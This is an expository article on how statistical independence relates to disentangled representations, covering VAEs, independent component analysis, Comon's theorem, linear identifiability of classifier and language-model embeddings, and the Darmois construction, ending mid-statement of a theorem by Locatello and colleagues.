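# Statistical Independence and Disentanglement in Learned Representations

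## What is the difference between independent factors and disentangled coordinates?

Representation learning is the branch of machine learning that turns raw inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph, into lists of numbers that later computations can use more easily. The list that a trained network computes from one input is a representation, or embedding, and each number in the list is a coordinate. Researchers have long hoped for disentangled representations, in which single coordinates correspond to meaningful properties, such as an object's position or colour. Much of this hope has rested on independence, because position and colour vary independently of each other in many collections of images. However, a network that breaks such data into independent parts need not end up with one part for position and one for colour. A good part of the confusion comes from the word "independent",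 which people apply to the things in the world, the numbers in the network, and the link between them.

### From factors to coordinates

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard two-step model of how data are generated. First, factors z = (z1, z2, ...) are drawn from a probability distribution. For a picture of one object on a plain background, z1 might be the object's horizontal position and z2 its colour. Then the factors produce the data x, here several thousand pixel values. The map from factors to data is called the mixing function because it combines the effects of the factors. In this example, a given pixel turns red only if the object is red and covers that spot, so hardly any pixel depends on position alone or colour alone.

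An encoder is a trained network that works in the opposite direction, computing the representation r(x) from the pixels. Since the pixels come from the factors, every coordinate of r(x) is a function of the factors. A coordinate follows one factor when only that factor can change it. If r1 changes both when the object slides sideways and when it changes colour, r1 is entangled. In the strict sense, a representation is disentangled when each coordinate follows only one factor. The order and scale of the coordinates are left free, so colour can be in r1 or r2, and position can run from left to right or from right to left.

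### Independence is more than zero correlation

Two variables are statistically independent when knowing the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Formally, p(z1, z2) = p(z1) p(z2) for every pair of values. With more variables, the joint distribution is the product of all the marginal distributions.

Zero correlation is a weaker condition than independence because it rules out only a straight-line trend. Suppose an object sits at the left, centre or right of an image, coded a = −1, 0 or 1, each with probability 1/3. Let b = a², so b is 1 at either edge and 0 in the centre. The average of a is 0, and so is the average of a·b, which equals a³. The covariance and correlation are therefore 0. But a and b are not independent, because a determines b. The product formula fails because a and b are both 0 with probability 1/3, while their separate probabilities of being 0 multiply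 to 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

The difference between decorrelation and independence matters because some common tools use only correlations. Principal component analysis (PCA), probably the oldest method for extracting features from data, finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) point out in *Representation Learning* that its outputs are decorrelated. They are independent only in special cases, chiefly when the data are jointly Gaussian (bell-shaped along every direction).

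### Three claims that people run together

Three different statements can hide behind "the representation captures the independent factors":

- **Independent factors.** In the world, position and colour obey the product formula.
- **Independent coordinates.** Across the dataset, the computed numbers r1 and r2 obey the product formula.
- **One factor per coordinate.** Only one factor can change r1, and only another can change r2.

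Independence, whether of factors or of coordinates, depends on how often combinations of their values occur. Coordinates are disentangled, with one factor per coordinate, because of how the function from factors to r behaves when one factor changes and the others stay fixed. Neither property implies the other, as two small examples show.

Suppose an object is on the left or right (z1 = 0 or 1) and red or blue (z2 = 0 or 1), with each property decided by a separate fair coin toss. The encoder copies position into r1 and sets r2 to 0 when z1 and z2 match and 1 when they differ.

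| Image | z1 | z2 | r1 | r2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| left, blue | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| right, red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| right, blue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

The factors are independent by construction. The coordinates are independent too, because each of the four pairs (r1, r2) comes up with probability 1/4 = 1/2 × 1/2. Nothing has gone missing, since r1 and r2 together give back the colour exactly. And yet r2 flips when the object moves and flips when the object changes colour, so it is entangled. Worse, r2 on its own is statistically independent of colour: among images with r2 = 1, half are red. Someone who went through the coordinates one by one looking for colour would find it nowhere. Nor would the statistics of r give the game away, because the clean encoder r = (z1, z2) also yields four equally likely pairs. (With continuous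 factors, rotating a pair of independent Gaussian variables does the same damage.)

Conversely, coordinates can be disentangled even when they are statistically dependent. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) uses the example of fruit, where bananas are usually yellow and strawberries rarely are. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 45% of images show a yellow banana, 45% a red strawberry, 5% a red banana and 5% a yellow strawberry. An encoder that puts shape in r1 and colour in r2 has one factor per coordinate. The sampled factors are dependent, since a yellow banana has probability 0.45 and independence would give 0.25, so the coordinates are dependent too. When r1 indicates a banana, there is a 90% chance that the fruit is yellow. Yet changing a banana's colour from yellow to red changes r2 but not r1. A correlation between a coordinate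 and a second factor is therefore not by itself evidence of entanglement.

### Autoencoders and what their training can reach

The encoder has no access to the factors, so it must be trained from the data alone. It is usually trained as part of an autoencoder, where the encoder compresses x into a few coordinates and a decoder rebuilds x from them. Training adjusts both networks together to make the reconstruction error small. This error depends on whether the information survives compression, not on how it is divided among the coordinates. For example, both the coin-toss encoder above and the clean one allow perfect reconstruction.

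A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise and a penalty. For each input, the encoder computes a mean and a variance for every coordinate, and the decoder receives random draws from the resulting bell curves. Writing r for those draws, the quantity that training maximises, which Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation*, write out in full, is the average over the data of

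E[log p(x | r)] − KL(q(r | x) ‖ p(r)).

The left-hand term is high when the decoder rebuilds x well. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another; here it compares the encoder's bell curves for one input with a fixed reference distribution p(r), normally a set of independent standard Gaussians. Averaged over the data, the penalty splits in two:

average KL(q(r | x) ‖ p(r)) = I(x; r) + KL(q(r) ‖ p(r)).

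The mutual information I(x; r) measures how much information the coordinates carry about the input, so penalising it limits what the encoder can pass to the decoder. The remaining term compares q(r), the distribution of the coordinates over the whole dataset, with the reference distribution, and pushes the coordinates towards independence. A popular variant, the β-VAE, multiplies the whole penalty by a number β greater than 1.

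This objective does not include the factors z. The penalty directly encourages independent coordinates, and one factor per coordinate can arise only as a by-product, with help from the architecture and the data. Training and use also differ slightly, because the penalty applies to the noisy samples, but most people discard the noise after training and use the means as the representation.

### Clean directions that are not axes

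A network can also separate the factors and still leave every coordinate entangled. In the blog post *Disentanglement != Axis Alignment*, Hristov trained β-VAEs with eight coordinates on images of a single ellipse, which could take 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions. He then encoded all the images and plotted them using the two coordinates with the smallest predicted variance, which were the most likely to encode position. Over ten runs with β = 1, the true positions formed a square in the plot, but the square was often tilted. When it was tilted, moving along either coordinate shifted the ellipse both horizontally and vertically, while moving along an edge of the square shifted it in only one of those directions. The test was a favorable one, since the decoder's design suits positions, and raising β to 10 aligned the square with the axes more consistently.

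Hristov counts the tilted square as disentangled, as his title indicates. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, agree and want neuroscientists and computer scientists to adopt this broader usage. They require a representation to encode the factors along perpendicular directions, whichever directions those are. When the encoding is also linear, one can recover each factor from a weighted sum of the coordinates, and in their view "there is nothing special about individual factors being encoded by individual neurons".

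*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) takes the opposite position. Its definition requires the data density to factor into a product of mutually independent one-dimensional pieces, each traced out by moving along one axis while the other coordinates stay fixed. The tilted square fails that test. A decoder with one coordinate for fruit shape and one for fruit colour would also fail, because shape and colour are not independent. In effect, the definition uses one word for two of the three claims above.

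Much of this disagreement depends on what people want to use the representation for. If the coordinates are tilted relative to the factors, someone with some labelled examples can easily fit a weighted sum of the coordinates to recover a factor, so the tilt hardly matters. But it misleads anyone who reads coordinate 3 by itself as horizontal position, because that coordinate also changes with other factors.

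### What "disentangled" means to different authors

Disentanglement has no agreed definition. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), which introduced one of the better-known VAE variants, says so and adopts the definition usually credited to Bengio and colleagues. As Almudévar and Ortega state it, a change in one coordinate corresponds to a change in one factor and leaves the other factors alone. Bengio and colleagues' own review is less rigid. It makes disentangling the factors of variation a goal, but says that some factors, such as the x, y and z position of an object, call for "a group of numbers". Bengio's *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) is looser still, and a tilted square meets its condition: a simple transformation of the representation, such as a linear one, should be enough to predict the factors, ideally using only a few of the coordinates.

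Even the one-to-one rule comes in two directions. Locatello and colleagues put it the other way round, so that a change in one factor should change one coordinate. The two versions can come apart:

- If colour is an angle θ on a hue circle and the encoder stores cos θ and sin θ, each coordinate follows colour only, but a change of colour moves both. Researchers say that such a representation is modular but not compact.
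- If a single coordinate holds 2·z1 + z2 for the two coin tosses, each factor changes just that one coordinate, but the coordinate follows both factors. It is compact and not modular.

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, surveyed earlier work and found general agreement on modularity but disagreement on compactness. Numerical scores for disentanglement differ in the same way. Dependence between factors also complicates information-based measures of modularity, because if a fruit's shape and colour are dependent, even a perfect shape coordinate carries information about colour. Almudévar and Ortega therefore condition on the factor, so that once the shape is known, the shape coordinate should reveal nothing further about colour.

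Higgins and colleagues left probability out of their own definition and started from transformations. Their example is a small grid world with one object, which can step left, right, up or down and can also step around a circle of hues. Stepping off one edge brings it back at the opposite edge. Each kind of step changes one aspect of the world and leaves the rest alone. Together the steps form a group, meaning a set of transformations that one can chain and undo, and the group splits into a product G = Gx × Gy × Gc of horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes. An encoding f is disentangled with respect to that split if it meets two conditions:

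1. Changing the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then applying a matching change to the representation: f(g·w) = g·f(w) for every world state w and transformation g.
2. The representation divides into subspaces, and each subspace responds to the transformations of one subgroup only.

A subspace may have any number of dimensions and need not line up with the coordinates. For example, the pair (cos θ, sin θ) can serve as a colour subspace, and a rotated pair of axes can serve as a position subspace. Rotations about three different axes are not separate factors, though they may look like it. Turning an object by 90° about one axis and then about another gives a different result from the same turns in the opposite order. The group of three-dimensional rotations therefore does not split into three, and all the rotations have to share one subspace.

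The definition's weakness is that it depends on how the group is split. The coin-toss encoder is entangled if the basic transformations are "move the object" and "change its colour". But the same group also splits into "change both at once" and "change the colour only", and the encoder is disentangled with respect to that split, because changing both flips only r1 and changing the colour flips only r2. Higgins and colleagues know that groups can split in ways that mix position with colour. They call such splits unnatural and leave the search for natural ones to later work. Their definition therefore fixes the form of a disentangled representation only after someone has chosen the factors.

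### Identifiability

Factors are identifiable when unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine them up to an agreed set of harmless changes. For disentanglement, these changes are usually reordering the coordinates and rescaling or relabelling each one separately, as *From Core to Detail* (Galperin and Köthe, 2026) describes. Suppose the only assumption is that the factors are independent. In the coin-toss world, the independent factors could then be "position" and "colour", or "position" and "match". Both pairs produce the same four images with the same frequencies, so no number of images can distinguish them, and converting one pair to the other takes more than reordering or relabelling. Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this result for continuous factors.

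Galperin and Köthe also distinguish two kinds of identifiability. A representation is structurally identifiable if learning recovers the factors of the process that generated the data, and statistically identifiable if repeated training runs arrive at the same coordinates. They aim for statistical identifiability because nobody knows the true process for natural images. Such stability is easy to check and worth having, but a network that learned "match" in every run would have it too.

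## Why does independence not fix the axes when the mixing is linear?

In the simplest case, linear mixing, each observed number is a weighted sum of the factors, x = Az, where A is a fixed matrix of weights. Undoing the mixing means finding weighted sums of the observations that give the factors back. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) gives the example of two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and the task is to separate the voices using only the recordings. Whether the voices' independence is enough to separate them depends on the shape of their distributions, and independence is not enough when the factors are Gaussian.

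### Two Gaussian factors, rotated by 30 degrees

Take two independent factors z1 and z2, each with a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and suppose that the representation is the same pair rotated by 30°:

r1 = cos 30° · z1 + sin 30° · z2 ≈ 0.87 z1 + 0.50 z2

r2 = −sin 30° · z1 + cos 30° · z2 ≈ −0.50 z1 + 0.87 z2

r1 gets 75% of its variance from z1 and 25% from z2, and raising z2 by one unit raises r1 by half a unit. Both coordinates are entangled, even though the correlation between r1 and z1 is 0.87, high enough that many people would label r1 "z1".

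They are also exactly independent. The joint density of the factors is

p(z1, z2) = (1/2π) exp(−(z1² + z2²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation preserves that distance, so r1² + r2² = z1² + z2², and the density of (r1, r2) is the same formula with r in place of z. It splits into a product just as before. On a scatter plot the data form a round cloud, which looks the same however far one turns it. No statistical test on r could reveal whether the angle was 30°, 10° or 0°, even with unlimited data.

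Statisticians knew this problem from factor analysis long before neural networks, and call it factor rotation. If one rotates the factors and adjusts the mixing matrix to compensate, the distribution of the data stays the same. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) point out in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that VAEs usually assume independent Gaussian coordinates and so have the same problem.

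### What whitening and PCA leave undone

Whitening is a linear transformation that makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. It can't undo the 30° rotation because the rotated pair is already white, with each variance equal to 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 and the covariance equal to −0.43 + 0.43 = 0. PCA can't undo it either, because the variance is the same in every direction. On a finite sample, PCA will still return a direction, but that direction will depend on sampling noise.

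If A is not a rotation, whitening reduces the number of unknowns in it. With two factors, A has four unknown entries, and the covariance matrix of the observations gives three constraints on them (two variances and one covariance). Whitening uses these constraints and leaves one unknown, an angle. With n factors, it reduces the unknowns from n² to n(n − 1)/2, which is why Hyvärinen and Oja describe it as solving half of the problem.

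PCA finds the factors in the special case where their variances differ and the mixing is a pure rotation. The data then form an ellipse whose long axis points along a factor. But a factor's variance depends on its units (a position in millimetres has a million times the variance of the same position in metres), and under general mixing the long axis also depends on the weights in A. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) presented independent component analysis (ICA) as an extension of PCA. ICA searches for a linear transformation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible, using more than variances and covariances. Gaussian data contain no further information for ICA to use, because the means, variances and covariances determine the whole distribution.

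### The corners of the square

If each factor is instead uniform between −√3 and √3, which also gives a variance of 1, the data fill a square whose sides are parallel to the axes. Rotating by 30° tilts the square and leaves r1 and r2 uncorrelated but no longer independent. r1 reaches its maximum of about 2.37 at only one corner, where r2 must be about 0.63, but when r1 is 0, r2 can lie anywhere between −2 and 2. Someone who sees only r can therefore tell that these are not the original axes.

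The rotation also shows up in each coordinate separately. For a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1, the excess kurtosis is E[y⁴] − 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian, negative for flat distributions and positive for spiky ones with heavy tails; for a uniform variable it is −1.2. When one adds independent variables their kurtoses add, and multiplying a variable by c multiplies its kurtosis (before any rescaling to unit variance) by c⁴. For a rotation by θ this gives

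kurt(r1) = cos⁴θ · kurt(z1) + sin⁴θ · kurt(z2) = −1.2 (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

At 30° the factor in brackets is 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625, so the kurtosis moves from −1.2 to −0.75.

| Rotation θ | cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ | Kurtosis of r1, uniform factors | Kurtosis of r1, Gaussian factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 15° | 0.875 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.625 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 90° | 1 | −1.2 | 0 |

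(At 90°, r1 equals z2, so the factors have only swapped places.) Mixing has brought r1 closer to a Gaussian, as expected from the central limit theorem, since sums of independent variables tend towards a Gaussian. We can therefore recover a factor by searching all the weighted sums with unit variance for the least Gaussian ones.

Hyvärinen and Oja also connect this search to independence. The total correlation of a set of coordinates measures how far their joint distribution is from the product of their individual distributions. A variable's negentropy measures how far its entropy falls below that of a Gaussian with the same variance. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and have unit variance, their total correlation equals a constant minus the sum of their negentropies. Making such coordinates as independent as possible therefore means making them, in total, as non-Gaussian as possible.

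### Comon's theorem

Comon proved that independence can determine linearly mixed factors up to order, scale and sign. Suppose that the factors are mutually independent, that none is constant and at most one is Gaussian, and that an invertible matrix mixes them without noise to give the observations. If an invertible linear map of the observations gives independent coordinates, then each coordinate is one of the factors multiplied by a non-zero constant. Pairwise independence of the coordinates is enough.

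*On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation* (Pavan and Miranda, 2018) traces the proof to a result that Darmois and Skitovich published separately in 1953. If two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then any variable with a non-zero weight in both sums must be Gaussian or constant. In the uniform example, z1 and z2 have non-zero weights in both r1 and r2, and neither is Gaussian or constant, so r1 and r2 cannot be independent.

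When the densities are smooth, a shorter proof by Hyvärinen and colleagues shows where the Gaussian exception comes from. After whitening, only a rotation by some angle θ is left. With p1 and p2 for the densities of the two factors, differentiating the log density of r once with respect to each coordinate gives

∂² log p(r1, r2) / ∂r1 ∂r2 = sin θ cos θ · [(log p2)″(z2) − (log p1)″(z1)].

If r1 and r2 are independent, log p(r1, r2) is a function of r1 plus a function of r2, so the left side is zero everywhere. The right side is then zero only if sin θ cos θ = 0 or the bracket is zero for all values of z1 and z2. In the first case, the rotation is a multiple of 90° and only swaps or flips the factors. In the second, both second derivatives must equal the same constant, because z1 and z2 vary freely. A log density with a constant second derivative is a parabola, so the distribution is Gaussian.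 Other angles are therefore possible only when both factors are Gaussian, and the axes are still fixed if only one is. If several of many factors are Gaussian, ICA can still recover the non-Gaussian ones, but the Gaussian ones stay mixed with one another.

The linear case does not require full independence. *Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) proves that pairwise mean independence is generally enough to identify A. Under this condition, knowing one factor may change the spread of another but not its average, as when two signals get louder and quieter together. The paper also shows that A is no longer identifiable in general if even one factor's average depends on one other factor.

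Under mean independence, the weaker condition, non-Gaussianity alone doesn't guarantee that we find the right axes. For example, rotating the uniform square by 45° gives a diamond. The diamond is symmetric, so the average of r2 is 0 for every value of r1, and the wrong axes satisfy mean independence. Full independence rules them out because the range of r2 narrows as r1 approaches a corner.

### How FastICA finds the axes

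FastICA, the algorithm that Hyvärinen and Oja present, searches for the least Gaussian directions as follows:

1. Subtract the mean from the data and whiten them. Call the result x.
2. Choose a random weight vector w of length 1. The candidate coordinate is y = wᵀx, a weighted sum of the whitened data.
3. Replace w with E[x g(wᵀx)] − E[g′(wᵀx)] w, where E is an average over the data and g is a chosen nonlinear function.
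4. Rescale w to length 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the old and new w lie along the same line.
6. To find another coordinate, start again from a new random vector. After every update, subtract its projections onto the vectors already found, then rescale it.

The function g is the derivative of the measure of non-Gaussianity, and step 3 approximates Newton's method for finding where that measure peaks. The choice g(y) = y³ corresponds to kurtosis and makes the algorithm easy to follow by hand. In terms of the unknown factors, the candidate coordinate is q1 z1 + q2 z2. With unlimited data, one update turns each weight qi into kurt(zi) · qi³. If the two factors have the same kurtosis, each round cubes the ratio q2/q1.

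If the algorithm starts from the rotated coordinate r1, the ratio is initially tan 30° ≈ 0.58. The first update reduces it to 0.19, or an angle of 10.9° from z1. The angle falls to 0.4° after the second update and to less than 0.0001° after the third. A start beyond 45° leads to z2 instead, and a start at exactly 45° stays there, though a random vector will almost never have exactly that angle. With Gaussian factors both kurtoses are 0, so the update gives the zero vector, and on a real sample the direction depends only on sampling noise. In practice people often prefer g(y) = tanh(y), because kurtosis depends on fourth powers and a few outliers can dominate it.

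Hyvärinen and Oja describe an experiment by Vigário and colleagues (1998) in which some of the factors were known. The experimenters used 122 sensors to record the magnetic field around a person's head while the person blinked, moved their eyes sideways and bit their teeth together, with a digital watch a metre away. FastICA separated the blinks, the eye movements and the heartbeat into different coordinates. It also separated the watch's signal after the experimenters filtered out slow signals. Biting took up two coordinates, apparently because it involved two sets of muscles. The components were matched to their causes by inspection, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with recorded factors, although the watch's signal is hard to mistake for brain activity.

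### An ordinary loss does not search

A network trained to classify or reconstruct its inputs normally has nothing like step 3. Suppose that one layer computes h = W1u from its input u, and the next layer computes W2h. Rotate the first layer's output by a matrix R, so that its weights become RW1, and change the next layer's weights to W2R⁻¹. The next layer then computes

(W2R⁻¹)(Rh) = W2h,

exactly as before. Every later number in the network is the same, and so is any loss that depends on the network's outputs.

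For example, suppose the next layer has to compute 3·z1. It can do so with the weights (3, 0) if h = (z1, z2), or with the weights (2.60, −1.50) if h = (r1, r2). The cancellation works for any invertible matrix R, not only a rotation, so R can also stretch or shear the representation.

This calculation does not depend on the distribution of the factors. When the factors are uniform, ICA could use the corners of the square in the data to find the angle, but the loss is the same at 0° and at 30°. Even where independence identifies the right axes, only a method that searches for independence, or for an equivalent such as non-Gaussianity, can use it to find them.

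The usual additions to training do not settle the angle either. Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, discourages some stretches but does not change under rotation. For example, the squares of (3, 0) and (2.60, −1.50) both add up to 9. Plain gradient descent also favors no angle. Rotating the starting weights rotates the whole training run, so if the starting weights are independent draws from one Gaussian, every rotation of the final solution is equally likely. A penalty on absolute values would depend on the angle, since the absolute values add up to 3 for the first set of weights and 4.10 for the second. An activation function that acts on each coordinate separately between the two layers would also make the angle matter, which is why single units in language models need a separate discussion.

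### How much the loss does fix

The loss leaves a representation free to change by any invertible linear map. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that for a large family of models this is the only freedom left in the last layer. The family includes many classifiers as well as language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. These models compute a vector f(x) from the input, compare it with a vector g(y) for each possible answer y, and turn the scores into probabilities:

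p(y | x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′)), with the sum over all possible answers y′.

In a language model, x is the text so far, y is a candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and f(x) is the representation just before the final layer.

Suppose that a second network, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities for every input. Take any two answers a and b and divide the probability of one by that of the other. The sums cancel, and taking logarithms gives

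(g′(a) − g′(b))ᵀ f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b))ᵀ f(x).

This is one linear equation connecting the two representations. If they each have M coordinates, M pairs of answers give M equations. If L is the matrix whose columns are the difference vectors g(a) − g(b), and L′ is the corresponding matrix for the second network, these equations become L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x). When both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = Bf(x), where B = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ is the same for every input.

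Roeder and colleagues call the existence of such pairs the diversity condition. It requires at least M + 1 possible answers, so a ten-class classifier can meet it only if its representation has at most nine coordinates, whereas a language model has tens of thousands of tokens. The theorem can't fix the axes without further assumptions, because replacing f with Bf and g with (Bᵀ)⁻¹g leaves every score unchanged.

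Real training uses finite data and stops early, so Roeder and colleagues also measured how close networks come to this limit. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two representations agree best and gives an average correlation of 1 if one is an exact linear map of the other. For pairs of networks trained on small photographs, agreement rose with more training, more data and wider layers. They also compared four public versions of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, after reducing each representation to its main principal components. The last layers agreed much more closely than three earlier layers did. A high score is not evidence that the coordinates match, because the measure allows any linear map, including a 30° rotation.

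Later work on identifiability builds on this theorem and clarifies its limits. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out that the theorem relates two learned representations to each other, not to the true factors. Galperin and Köthe call this statistical rather than structural identifiability. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities are exactly equal. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models whose output distributions are very close in KL divergence, but whose representations differ greatly and are related by a nonlinear map.

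The restriction to the last layer is easier to relax. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero et al., 2026) proves that if the final outputs are fixed, earlier layers are also approximately fixed across training runs, up to rotations, reflections and shifts. The approximation is good when the later layers roughly preserve distances, and applying ICA after training can remove much of the remaining rotation.

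## What changes when the mixing is nonlinear?

Most data of interest are mixed nonlinearly. For example, a pixel in a picture of a coloured object is not a weighted sum of the object's position and colour, so Comon's theorem does not apply. Nonlinear ICA searches for independent coordinates among all smooth functions of the data, not only weighted sums. This search does not identify the factors, because infinitely many nonlinear functions turn the data into independent coordinates that still mix the factors, whatever distributions the factors have.

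### Why non-Gaussian factors no longer help

In the linear case, non-Gaussian factors determine the axes because shifting and rescaling a variable cannot change the shape of its distribution. If the factors are uniform, a coordinate whose distribution is closer to Gaussian must be a mixture. A nonlinear function can give a variable's distribution any shape, so shape is no longer evidence of mixing.

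The standard tool for changing the shape of a variable's distribution is its cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(v) = P(V ≤ v), which gives the proportion of cases at or below v. F(V) is in effect the rank of a case on a scale from 0 to 1. These ranks are always uniformly distributed, since 10% of cases rank below 0.1, 20% below 0.2, and so on. If Φ is the CDF of a standard Gaussian, then Φ⁻¹(F(V)) has exactly a standard Gaussian distribution, whatever continuous distribution V had. The median of V maps to 0 and the 90th percentile to 1.28.

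This kind of relabelling counts as harmless, and independence could not rule it out anyway. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues note in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) that if two factors are independent, any function of one is independent of any function of the other. But Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that relabelling can also make a wrong answer look right. Someone who has found independent coordinates that mix the factors can reshape each coordinate until it has exactly the distribution of a true factor.

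### The Darmois construction

Darmois, whose theorem on weighted sums lies behind the linear result, also found a construction in the early 1950s that rules out a nonlinear counterpart. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) generalised it in the paper that most later work cites for the non-uniqueness of nonlinear ICA. For two observed variables x1 and x2, it goes as follows:

1. Choose almost any smooth function of the data, s = h(x1, x2), as the first coordinate. The only real requirement is that s and x2 together determine x1, so that no information is lost. The simplest choice is s = x1.
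2. Replace s with its rank, r1 = P(S ≤ s).
3. Among all the data points with the same value of s, find the rank of x2. This is the conditional CDF, r2 = P(X2 ≤ x2 | S = s).
4. If the coordinates should have some other distribution, relabel each one separately.

Step 3 makes r2 independent of r1. Within every group of data points that share a value of s, the ranks are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so s gives no information about r2.

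For example, suppose two lamps have independent brightnesses z1 and z2, each uniform between 0 and 1. One meter reads their combined light, x1 = z1 + z2, and another reads only the second lamp, x2 = z2. Take x1 as the first coordinate. When the combined light is 0.8, the second lamp is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.8, so its rank is z2/0.8. In general, the construction gives

r1 = x1²/2 and r2 = x2/x1, if x1 ≤ 1;

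r1 = 1 − (2 − x1)²/2 and r2 = (x2 − x1 + 1)/(2 − x1), if x1 > 1.

| First lamp z1 | Second lamp z2 | Combined light x1 | r1 | r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

Brightening the first lamp from 0.2 to 0.4 changes both coordinates, and so does dimming the second from 0.6 to 0.3. Yet r1 and r2 are exactly independent and uniform, and together they determine both brightnesses. They are also easy to interpret, since r1 is the total brightness relabelled, and r2 is the second lamp's share of the total when that total is at most 1.

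The mixing in this example is linear and the factors are uniform, so ordinary ICA would recover the two lamps. The ambiguity appears only because the search allows nonlinear functions of the readings. The construction recovers both lamps if we choose the difference x1 − x2, which is the first lamp's brightness, as the first coordinate, because the second coordinate is then z2. But independence gives no reason to prefer this choice to the total, or to almost any other function of the readings.

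The same recipe extends to any number of variables. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) compares Hyvärinen and Pajunen's version to Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which makes a set of vectors perpendicular one at a time. Their version replaces each new variable with its rank among the cases that agree on all the earlier coordinates, and this rank is independent of those coordinates. Gresele and colleagues add that taking the variables in a different order gives a different solution. The construction also works when the original factors are dependent, so finding independent coordinates does not show that the original factors were independent.

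The construction needs a small adjustment for images because it assumes as many observed variables as factors, whereas two factors can determine thousands of pixels. Once a few pixels are known, the rest may be fully determined, so they have no remaining variation to rank. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by rotating the factors and applying the construction to the rotated factors instead of the pixels. The result is still a function of the image, since the image determines the factors.

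### Rotating by way of a Gaussian

Another construction leaves the data alone and shuffles the factors. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, trace the general idea to Hyvärinen and Pajunen as well: find a smooth function that mixes the factors but leaves their joint distribution unchanged. When the factors are Gaussian, a rotation is such a function. When they are not, we can make them Gaussian, rotate them, and undo the change of shape:

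1. Replace each factor with its rank, and each rank with the Gaussian value that has the same rank: gi = Φ⁻¹(Fi(zi)), where Fi is the CDF of zi.
2. Rotate the pair (g1, g2).
3. Turn each rotated value back into a rank with Φ, then into a value with the original factor's distribution by using the inverse of Fi.

Take two independent factors, both uniform between 0 and 1, so that each factor is already its own rank. A 30° anticlockwise rotation gives

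r1 = Φ(0.87 g1 − 0.50 g2) and r2 = Φ(0.50 g1 + 0.87 g2).

For the point (0.9, 0.5), the Gaussian values are 1.28 and 0. The rotation turns them into 1.11 and 0.64, and the corresponding ranks are 0.87 and 0.74. Four points show the pattern:

| z1 | z2 | r1 | r2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.87 |

With z1 held at 0.9, raising z2 from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers r1 from 0.87 to 0.68 and raises r2 from 0.74 to 0.96. Both coordinates are entangled, but they are also independent and uniform. Rotating the independent standard Gaussians g1 and g2 produces two new independent standard Gaussians, and applying Φ to each one separately makes it uniform.

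When we rotated the uniform square directly, we could read the angle from its corners. Here the scatter plot of (r1, r2) is the same evenly filled square as before, with its sides parallel to the axes. The function swirls the points within the square, acting like a 30° rotation near the centre and bending further out. It never changes the area of a region, so a uniform density stays uniform. The correlation of r1 is about 0.86 with z1 and −0.48 with z2, so r1 could be mistaken for z1 almost as easily as in the Gaussian case.

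The ambiguity is much larger than a single unknown angle. In step 2, the angle can vary smoothly with distance from the origin, because turning each ring of a round Gaussian cloud by a different amount leaves the cloud unchanged. For example, the rotation could leave points within a distance of 1 in place and turn only those farther out. Each coordinate would then follow one factor for the more typical images and mix the two for the rest, but the distribution would stay the same.

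### The theorem of Locatello and colleagues

Locatello and colleagues turned this construction into a general theorem about disentanglement, which they label Theorem 1. Let d > 1, and let z = (z1, ..., zd) have any distribution P whose density is a product, p(z) = p(z1) · ... · p(zd). Then there is an infinite family of bijective functions f from the support of z to itself such that

- ∂fi(u)/∂uj ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j; and
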